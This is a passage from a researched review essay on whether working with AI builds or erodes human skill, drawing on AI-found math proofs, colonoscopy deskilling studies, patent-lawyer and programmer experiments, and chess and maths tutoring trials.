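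By 28 October, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof, trading some speed for simplicity. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the argument, but does not say whether either man used AI. He also reports that Bernardo Subercaseaux observed a new consequence for a standard model of computation. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study its proof.

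A later proof came with a fuller account of how its authors worked. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes the statement that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass attached to their 18-page version a month afterwards. They wrote that they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into formal proofs, but that the main ideas were their own. If so, the paper is evidence of human understanding, but the two experts worked with an AI throughout, and it is unknown what they could have done without one.

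People also built on an AI result after OpenAI's model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. According to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*, OpenAI sent the proof to the mathematician Will Sawin at the start of a weekend, and by Monday he had decided to write a paper improving it. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

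This is what learning from a machine should look like, but it doesn't show whether the experts became more skilled or just had better material to work with. Mathematicians have always picked up techniques from each other's papers. A new technique lets an expert prove more even if she is no better at inventing the next one.

How much experts can learn also depends on the kind of result. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several experts would have found a proof of Erdős's conjecture much richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually require new insights that apply elsewhere. In The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Timothy Gowers distinguishes true counterexamples, which overturn something that people had good reason to believe, from first known examples. He thinks another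 OpenAI result, a group that is not "sofic" (roughly, one that finite permutations cannot approximate), was only a first known example, because few experts had strongly believed that no such group existed.

### Hundreds of proofs that nobody had read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts, which solved 372 major open problems according to Fortnow's post *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). In *Podcast about the Topic*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and used around three hours of computation for each one it solved. Whole communities had spent years on these problems, so even a 9% success rate suggests superhuman ability. The system was worse than a careful human author at explaining its proofs. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of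 them yet.

Among them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 4, with numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Suppose some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. The conjecture says that even finding values that satisfy 1% of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. The proof checker Lean had checked the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, and her first impression was that the author might have been on psychedelics. Important claims were scattered across the paper, and she had to ask OpenAI's model Astra to gather them.

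She spent most of the next few weeks on it, with Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. By the end of October she had given two talks on the proof. In the abstract for a third, she gave her own "mental map" of it. She identified a new code as the main innovation and picked out two smaller ideas that could be useful elsewhere. Aaronson thinks she probably understands the proof as well as anyone, but she is a leading specialist who worked almost full-time on this one result out of 372.

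A mathematician can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours verifying a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad. When he began to present it, his adviser, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow had none. He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

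Fortnow doubts that this problem is new. Mathematicians often wrote badly before AI, and he gave up on fully understanding some famous human proofs. He also cites Noam Nisan's view that a badly written proof can teach more, because readers have to work out the details themselves. Such a proof would be a desirable difficulty, at least for readers who can get through it. Fortnow welcomes using AI to get past a single obstacle in a proof.

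Reading an AI's proof sometimes seems not to be worth the effort. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes an open problem of his that ChatGPT solved. The proof looked well written, but it gave little intuition, introduced a lot of notation and continued where most mathematicians would have looked for something simpler. Proving the result himself seemed easier than reading the proof. ChatGPT had still helped, because he now knew which way the answer would go.

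Experts may need time to absorb a proof even when it builds on their own work. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a proof that settled a question he had left open in 2016. It starts where his paper stopped and uses further tricks to get past the limits of his method. He still expected to need time to digest it.

Companies can also have experts work through an AI's result before it is published. A day before OpenAI's release, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman posted faster algorithms for two classic problems, one of which is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. An Anthropic model had supplied the crucial idea, and Anthropic had paid the two researchers to write it up, so readers got a proof from people who understood it. But, as Aaronson points out, this lets a private company choose which mathematicians get the job, while OpenAI's approach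 leaves mathematicians racing to do work that may earn them little credit.

AI can also help improve results faster than experts can follow. In 2016, Aaronson and Adam Yedidia proved that the standard axioms of set theory cannot determine the 8,000th Busy Beaver number, a measure of how long simple programs of a given size can run before they stop. By 19 October 2026, a rapid series of AI-assisted improvements had extended this result from the 8,000th number down to the 230th. Aaronson wrote that he had not kept track of all the improvements.

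### Students and the struggle to find a proof

Aaronson quotes Quanta's Jordana Cepelewicz, who compares getting a proof from AI to being teleported to the top of a mountain in fog. A climber would have learned to navigate, invented tools and perhaps found something useful on the way up. Missing the climb matters most for students, who struggle with problems partly to learn how to do research. Aaronson is more optimistic. He thinks mathematicians can still find the path up any mountain they care about, with the machine as a guide, and that keeping a community that wants to do so will be harder.

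Some students already do research by directing a model. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* describes two teams that reached the same result with AI. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, on one team, reported that the model had produced the construction and the main proof ideas, which they refined and verified. The other solution came from Ragavan, a third-year doctoral student, who let a model work for two hours at a time and redirected it between rounds. This gave him practice in choosing directions and judging attempts, but less in inventing a construction, which until recently was much of what a doctorate in the subject taught.

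The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, whose statement Aaronson reproduces, said OpenAI's release began the process of human understanding rather than completing it. The group also warned that mathematical research cannot consist only of understanding results from AI companies. Mathematicians must be able to ask their own questions and develop their own approaches, which requires fair access to the tools. Students who only explained finished proofs would practise just one part of research.

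### More papers on fewer topics

Outside mathematics, the broadest evidence comes from publication records. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also in Nature, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and used a language model to identify those whose authors had used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

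Science as a whole became narrower. Hao and colleagues mapped papers in a mathematical space, with similar subjects close together, and compared how much of the space different samples covered. AI use was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists working on related research. A likely reason is that AI tools work best where data is already plentiful, which draws researchers to the same established questions. Some Go openings also became more uniform after 2016, though perhaps not only because of AI.

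The individual gains are hard to interpret. A laboratory that adopts AI early is likely to have more money and more ambitious staff, so its scientists might have published more anyway. The records also go back decades, to a time when "AI" mostly meant statistical tools for narrow tasks, so they are weak evidence about systems that find results themselves. Most importantly, papers and citations measure what scientists produce with AI's help, so a chemist who publishes three times as much with a prediction tool may have become better at chemistry, worse at it, or neither.

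The findings of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a widely cited paper, should carry no weight, including its often repeated claim that AI helps top scientists most. Aidan Toner-Rodgers wrote it as a doctoral student at MIT. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper had reported that 1,018 scientists at a large American company were given an AI tool in random order, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials, with the largest gains among the best scientists.

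### The hobbyists who rebuilt video games

People can also stop practising a skill because AI removes the reason for the work. Game companies usually release only the finished program, not the source code their programmers wrote. For years, hobbyists reconstructed this code by hand, testing each piece by compiling it and comparing the result with the released program. A large game could take a group of volunteers years.

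This kind of work suits AI agents because a computer can check every attempt. By autumn 2026, agents were rebuilding games much faster than volunteers ever had. On 15 October the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing. As 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), the site blamed AI for breaking the community side of the work.

Agents may now reconstruct the code of more games while fewer people learn how to do it. Nobody has measured whether the former volunteers have lost any skill, so the closure is evidence of displacement rather than deskilling. Go tournaments remain worthwhile even though a program could beat every player, because spectators want to watch people play. But volunteers have much less reason to rebuild a game's code once an agent has done it. Mathematics falls between these two cases. One proof is enough to establish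 that a theorem is true, but mathematicians still want a proof they can understand, as the response to the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed.

### Testing researchers without AI

The publication records, the mathematicians' accounts and the individual studies in Fan's map all lack a test of researchers' unassisted ability before and after they began using AI. The evidence therefore suggests that AI has improved scientists' and mathematicians' results and, in some cases, their understanding, but it doesn't measure how their own ability has changed.

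Such a test would be harder to design than one for Go players. Research problems differ greatly in difficulty, nobody can set the same one twice, and no engine can grade a half-finished idea. Researchers could still do shorter tasks without AI, such as finding the error in a flawed proof, choosing the most promising of several experiments, or proving a small new result in an afternoon. If half of a group of volunteers got an AI system a year before the others, comparing the two halves at the end of that year would show how the AI had affected their performance on these tasks. But the second half would have to go without AI for a year, and by late 2026 few mathematicians would have agreed to that.

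## What happens to working professionals when the AI is taken away?

Doctors, lawyers and customer-support agents repeat similar tasks, so they are easier to test without AI than mathematicians are. The results vary widely. After experienced doctors in Poland started working with AI, they found fewer precancerous growths without it than before, but doctors in Norway and Japan showed no decline. Senior patent lawyers who had used AI for three months later did better without it than colleagues who had not used it in the experiment.

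None of the AI tools in these studies was clearly superhuman at the professional's whole task. The tools mostly saved effort, caught oversights or passed on what good practitioners already knew, so professionals had less to learn from them than Go players had from Go engines. But professionals could still lose skill by relying on the tools.

### The decline in Polish colonoscopies

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the patient's large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the percentage of procedures in which she finds at least one. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI tools draw a box on the live video around anything that looks like a growth.

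Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were part of a randomised trial, so the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

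Without AI, their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that overreliance on AI was partly to blame.

On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was still a smaller share than before the tool was introduced. A hospital that compared only days with and without AI would conclude that the tool had added about 3 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group were also using AI in other procedures.

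But the patients had changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 procedures in the three months after introducing the AI, up from 795 in the three months before. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have rushed more. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference to the result. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

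The result on AI days makes this objection stronger. In an earlier trial, the same tool raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the later patients would have had a rate of 21% or 22% without AI, even without deskilling, a gain of that size would bring it to 25% or 26%, about what the centres recorded with AI. A change in patients could therefore explain the rates both with and without AI. Deskilling could too, because the doctor still steers the camera when the AI is on, and a careless inspection would lower both rates. Figures for the same months from similar centres without AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

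The decline was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, so the five women accounted for about two-thirds of the total drop. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per procedure as before. Any extra growths they missed were therefore probably less dangerous, although advanced adenomas were too rare to be sure.

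The AI was good at noticing growths on the screen, but it could not move the camera to look behind a fold. Such tools reduce the share of adenomas that doctors miss from 35.3% to 16.1%, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. The best doctors gain less from them. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at centres that already found many adenomas, AI did not significantly raise the detection rate, though it helped junior endoscopists. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports a similar result at expert centres. In that trial, an AI system was also no better than expert endoscopists at telling precancerous growths from harmless ones.

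### No decline in Norway or Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists across 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the intestine's lining) that they judged to be 5 millimetres or larger.

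| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. They seemed to keep part of that gain after the AI was removed, but this was mostly because the three with the lowest initial rates did only 56 of the 476 procedures in the last phase, compared with 299 of 678 in the first. Adjusting for differences between the doctors almost eliminated the gain that seemed to remain. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in Poland was 0.69. The Norwegian results are therefore inconsistent with a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, at least for polyps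 of this size.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, the doctors were still using it on other days. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A decline that occurs only while doctors alternate between working with and without AI might soon disappear once they always work without it.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have depended little on the AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing, so they may have paid it little attention. The measure also leaves out the smallest growths, which are the ones AI mainly helps doctors find, so any decline in finding those would not have shown up in the results.

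The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), lasted longer. It compared 4,712 procedures from 2021 to 2023, some with AI and some without, at a hospital that had installed it in half of its endoscopy rooms. Fifty-three endoscopists carried them out (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived continued to improve in procedures without it, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

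This is evidence against a steady decline over three years, but doctors also gain experience in that time, which could hide a small loss. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team and that all the data came from one hospital.

In both the Polish and the Japanese study, doctors also continued to do many procedures without AI. Routine use may leave them much less practice without it. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 endoscopists in the US veterans' health system. About three-quarters said they used AI in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

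### Doctors who trained with AI

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI did better without it than doctors who had never trained with it. This is evidence against the concern that doctors who learn with AI might not learn to spot growths themselves. The study compared three doctors from each group on the first 1,000 colonoscopies each did without AI after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They found sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook, in 12.5% of patients, against 7.1%.

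The Polish centres in Budzyń and colleagues' study used the same AI product. Trainees may have learned to recognise more growths because its boxes marked ones they would otherwise have missed. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have inspected the intestine for longer, typically nine minutes rather than eight, but the inspection time was missing for 38% of procedures.

With 6,000 patients, chance differences between patients are unlikely to explain the difference in detection rates. But only six doctors took part, and the researchers did not assign them to the two kinds of training at random. The three who trained with AI may have been more careful to begin with. Even if all three had outperformed each of the other three, dividing the six at random would produce that result one time in 20. The study shows that people can train with AI and become good endoscopists, but it is weak evidence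 that AI made them better.

### Customer support during outages

*Generative AI at work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support agents at a software business who had an AI assistant for their text chats. With its suggestions, agents resolved 15% more issues on average, and the newer and less skilled agents gained most. The assistant sometimes had outages, which let the researchers see how agents worked without it. During these outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026).

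The assistant was not superhuman. It had learned from the work of the most productive agents how to diagnose a customer's problem, find the relevant information and communicate with the customer. An agent who has seen it suggest the same question for twenty failed installations can remember to ask that question herself, so the assistant could spread the best agents' methods to everyone else.

Agents remained faster during the outages, but this doesn't show which of these skills they had acquired. Some of their speed could also have come from practice, which improves new agents even without AI. Faster chats also aren't necessarily better, since an agent can save time by sending a standard reply that doesn't solve the customer's problem.

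Consultants retained much less in another experiment. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training used AI to do data-science tasks. Their new abilities did not last once the AI was taken away, and the researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants had little data-science skill to lose, so this was not deskilling. A consultant who has an AI write one statistical program may learn nothing she can apply to the next, whereas an agent answers similar questions all day and can reuse what she sees.

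### A three-month experiment with patent lawyers

The best evidence on experts comes from an experiment with patent lawyers, because it was randomised, lasted for months and tested the lawyers without AI. A patent's claims define what the inventor can stop others from making. Suppose claim 1 covers a bicycle with a folding frame, and claim 2 covers such a bicycle with a hinge below the seat. If someone had already built a folding bicycle, a court might reject claim 1 but uphold claim 2. A good patent lawyer has to foresee which narrower claims her client may need.

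*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) is a study design registered before the results were known. Autor and his colleagues planned to recruit up to 350 lawyers and give about two-thirds of them a specialised AI tool, with training, to use in their daily work. The rest would work as before. In two rounds of tests three months apart, each lawyer would draft five to eight dependent claims (claims that narrow an earlier one) and a detailed description of an invention, then correct two drafts by other people. Two experts who didn't know which lawyers had used AI would score the work from 1 to 5 on qualities such as technical accuracy and legal strength.

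The results appeared in September 2026 in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, by Autor and colleagues. According to Yao, AI improved the lawyers' drafts while they used it. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had been given the tool outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers who had been given it did no better than the control group on average, but they more often scored either poorly or well.

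An average can completely hide this kind of effect. Suppose ten junior lawyers would each have scored 3 if they had never used the tool. If five learn from it and score 4, while the other five use it instead of thinking for themselves and score 2, the average is still 3. Autor and colleagues interpret their results similarly, as AI speeding up learning for some junior lawyers and replacing it for others.

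Random assignment makes it likely that the tool caused the wider spread, but it can't show why a particular junior lawyer did well or badly. The lawyers decided how to use the tool, and those who learned from it may have been more capable or curious to begin with. The training that came with the tool may also have had an effect, since a course on using AI to draft patents may teach something about drafting them. Some of the researchers worked for Google, which wanted more people to use the tool, though the experts who scored the work could not easily have favoured it without knowing who had used it.

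The study did not test whether the tool alone could draft a better patent than the best lawyers, so there is no basis for calling it superhuman. The senior lawyers' gain suggests that an expert can learn from an AI that is no better than she is. She might learn a new way to phrase a claim, or get more practice at finding faults in a draft.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin tested whether programmers learn a new skill while AI helps them use it. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that lets a program run several activities at once. None had used Trio before. Half could ask GPT-4o for help, which could write correct code for both tasks on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

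According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, those who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The often quoted "17% lower" therefore means 17 percentage points. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how Trio fails. They would need the same skill to check AI-written code.

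From screen recordings, the researchers identified six ways of using the AI.

| Use of AI | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
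| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The 12 developers in the top three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69%. But the developers chose how to use the AI, as Fan also stresses, so those who asked for explanations may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Taken together, the developers who used AI in the more successful ways scored about the same as those who had no AI.

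The conditions encouraged developers to delegate to the AI. The researchers asked them to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, so they had little reason to spend time understanding code that already worked. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not test lasting learning.

GPT-4o was hardly superhuman at these tasks, since any programmer who knew Trio could have completed them. Much stronger coding agents are now widely used. Shen and Tamkin expect such agents to reduce learning further, because a developer can get the code she needs without thinking through a series of questions.

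Their early trials also showed how hard it can be to keep participants from using AI. On the first recruitment platform, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers switched to another platform and checked screen recordings to make sure people followed the rules. An online study that only asks people not to use AI may understate the difference between the groups.

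### Does prior expertise protect people?

Years of experience alone do not seem to keep professionals from doing worse after using AI. The Polish endoscopists had decades of experience, and their detection rate still fell, though the cause is uncertain. More than half of the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had been programming for at least seven years, and among these developers, too, those without AI scored higher. They were new to Trio, so they may have been no better than novices at telling which parts of the AI's code were worth understanding.

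Senior patent lawyers, by contrast, used AI for work they already knew well. A senior lawyer can practise her judgement by spotting that an AI's draft claim is too broad and working out how to narrow it. A junior lawyer who doesn't notice the problem doesn't get that practice. This would explain why the senior lawyers gained more reliably, but the experiment did not test this directly.

In colonoscopy, an endoscopist's detection rate before AI may matter more than her years of experience. The Japanese doctors who started with high rates continued to improve, while the Polish centres with high rates declined most. Regression to the mean could explain the Polish decline, but it should also have lowered the high rates in Japan, which makes the improvement there more impressive.

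The kind of skill may also matter. Finding growths on a moving image requires constant attention, and a doctor with thirty years of experience can lose focus as easily as one with three. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If the Polish doctors had only become less watchful, they might recover after a few weeks without AI, while a lawyer who has forgotten how to draft a claim would probably need much longer.

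Expertise only partly protects professionals from bad AI advice. Yao cites a study by Jussupow and colleagues in which incorrect AI advice led both novice physicians and experienced radiologists to make more wrong diagnoses than no advice did. Often they had not sufficiently checked their own reasoning or the AI's. A radiologist who can make the right diagnosis alone may still accept a wrong one from the AI.

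Even where expertise protects people, they first have to acquire it. Robotic surgery, which Yao describes as a precedent, made acquiring it harder before AI assistants existed. The robot let an expert surgeon control the operation from a console, so she needed less help from trainees, and they got less practice. The approved way of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees developed other ways to learn.

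## Does it matter whether the AI gives answers or hints?

Learners who can get an answer from an AI before trying a problem themselves tend to learn less than learners who get only hints or alerts. Two randomised experiments, one in school mathematics and one in chess, compared these forms of help directly. The results can help explain why AI makes some people better and others worse. But nearly all the people studied were still learning a skill, so the results are only indirect evidence about experts, who already have a skill they could lose and can often judge an answer for themselves.

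### Getting the answer before trying

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students practised mathematics in sessions covering about 15% of the curriculum, then took an exam without AI. During practice, one group had GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. Another had GPT Tutor, which used the same model. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* explains that GPT Tutor drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only their usual resources, such as the textbook.

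Compared with students who had no AI, the GPT Base group did 48% better in practice and 17% worse on the exam. The GPT Tutor group did 127% better in practice, with no detectable loss on the exam. These are relative changes, so if students without AI solved 30 out of 100 practice problems, the GPT Base group would solve about 44 and the GPT Tutor group about 68. If students without AI also scored 30 on the exam, the GPT Base group would score about 25.

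The hints seem to have prevented harm without helping students learn more. GPT Tutor's users more than doubled their practice scores, but they did about as well on the exam as students who had never had AI. Both groups of AI users overestimated themselves. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that GPT Base users thought they had learned as much as their peers, and GPT Tutor users thought they had done significantly better.

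*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used GPT-4 as a crutch. But the two chatbots also differed in accuracy. A simulation of the experiment, also called *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, points out that GPT Tutor was less likely to make errors because its instructions contained the correct solution. Some GPT Base users may have done worse on the exam because the chatbot had taught them something false.

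The accuracy of the help can't explain the results of the chess experiment, because both groups used the same platform. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited 216 chess club members who had trained for at least a year. For 12 weeks, they played training games against an engine set to their level. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the platform alerted players when a position contained an important opportunity, but didn't show them the move. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them that move and why it mattered. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move immediately.

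When tested without AI, players who had trained without the button improved by 64%, and those who had trained with it improved by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap remained in tests weeks after the training ended.

Both groups saw best moves and explanations, but only one could get the answer before making an attempt. The experiment therefore did not compare people who got answers with people who never did. This difference in timing may help explain how Go professionals could improve with engines that give answers but no hints. A professional has to play her tournament games alone and can only ask the engine afterwards what she should have done.

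Players who had the button asked for about five moves per game in the first week and 11 by week 12, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. They also played 24% fewer training games, and many said the button made training less rewarding. If learning had been proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have cut the gain from 64% to about 49%. The gain actually fell to 30%, so the drop probably had other causes too. The losses came from requests in positions that were difficult but within the player's reach, while requests in very easy or very hard positions made little difference. But players chose when to press the button, so this finding is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups.

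Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing experts, since chess engines are superhuman and the players were not beginners. Greater skill did not protect players from learning less when they had the button. Those who already spent more hours a week on chess lost less, but even they learned less with the button than without it. Players also knew the button was hurting their learning. One told the researchers that using it "won't win me games against humans later on", and Glessmer notes that 40% of the players who had it would choose training with no tips in future. Still, club players are far from masters, and the experiment tested how they improve rather than how they keep a skill they already have.

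### Feedback on a person's own attempt

An AI can also leave the whole task to the learner and comment afterwards. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 adults to comfort a chatbot playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or whose parent had cancer. Each participant had three short text conversations. Between conversations, some got written feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos by a human expert, some got both, and the rest got neither.

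The coach raised people's scores by 0.98 standard deviations compared with practice alone, the videos by 0.55, and the combination by 1.26. People who only practised hardly changed. Just 2.9% of them improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 21.6% of those who had the coach. The practice-only group did all the work themselves but, without feedback, learned little. One reason may be that people couldn't see what was wrong. After their conversations, 87% of participants thought they had shown understanding well, but the language model's grades supported this in only 9% of cases.

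GPT-4o coached the participants and graded their conversations using the same principles, so they may partly have learned to satisfy this particular grader. Human judges did tend to prefer the conversations it scored higher. But the average gain from coaching was only about 2.9 points on a scale from −12 to 12. Kumar and colleagues say that a judge would prefer a conversation with that advantage about two-thirds of the time, but their own regression implies about 58%. The final conversation also came within minutes of the coaching. No group had an AI write the replies for them, so the experiment shows that feedback is better than no feedback, but not whether hints are better than answers.

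Help can also be too demanding for a beginner. *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) followed 329 students in a university design and programming course for a semester. The students wrote study materials, such as multiple-choice questions, and got AI feedback on their drafts. One group got directive feedback, in which the AI told them what to change, for example to lengthen the wrong options so that the right one didn't stand out. Another got reflective feedback, in which the AI only asked questions, such as whether all the wrong options belonged to the same category. A third group got a mixture.

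Students revised 21.1% of their drafts after directive feedback, 12.1% after reflective feedback and 27.5% after the mixture. Fan concludes that novices who got only reflective prompts often failed to act on them. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that the most demanding help is always best, but the evidence for it is thin. The finished work was about equally good in all three groups (average scores 3.62, 3.72 and 3.75 out of 5). A student who has thought about a question may also sensibly decide to leave her draft alone. The students took no test without AI, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of feedback taught them most.

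### Why ordinary chatbots helped some learners and harmed others

An ordinary chatbot gives answers or explanations, depending on what people ask for. Several trials randomised only who could use one and let people choose how to use it, with conflicting results.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Two used fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and one used reading comprehension. About half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. Its instructions included each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

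In the first fractions experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, and the control group solved 74%. The researchers inflated this gap by excluding anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, because weak participants could pass that test with the AI's help. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI, but only 6 of the 191 with it. The second experiment screened everyone on easy problems without AI, and the gap was smaller, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. In the reading experiment, the AI group solved 76% and the control group 89%. The AI groups also skipped more problems in all three experiments, although the difference in the second could be due to chance.

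The AI had the correct solutions, so these results also show that an AI can harm later performance without giving wrong answers. That makes the crutch explanation of the Turkish results more plausible.

In the second experiment, most people with access to the AI asked it for solutions. This is substitute use, in which the AI does work the person would otherwise have done as practice. Others asked for hints or clarification, which is complement use, because they still had to do the work.

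| How people said they used the AI | Number | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The losses were concentrated among people who asked for answers, but this doesn't prove that the answers caused the losses. In the table, people who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than the control group, even though both groups had worked without help. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated, in ways that three easy screening problems did not reveal. People who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated.

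Glessmer objects that participants who earned a flat fee had little reason to think hard once their AI was gone. The control group earned the same fee, so pay alone can't explain the difference, but suddenly losing the AI may have discouraged people. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

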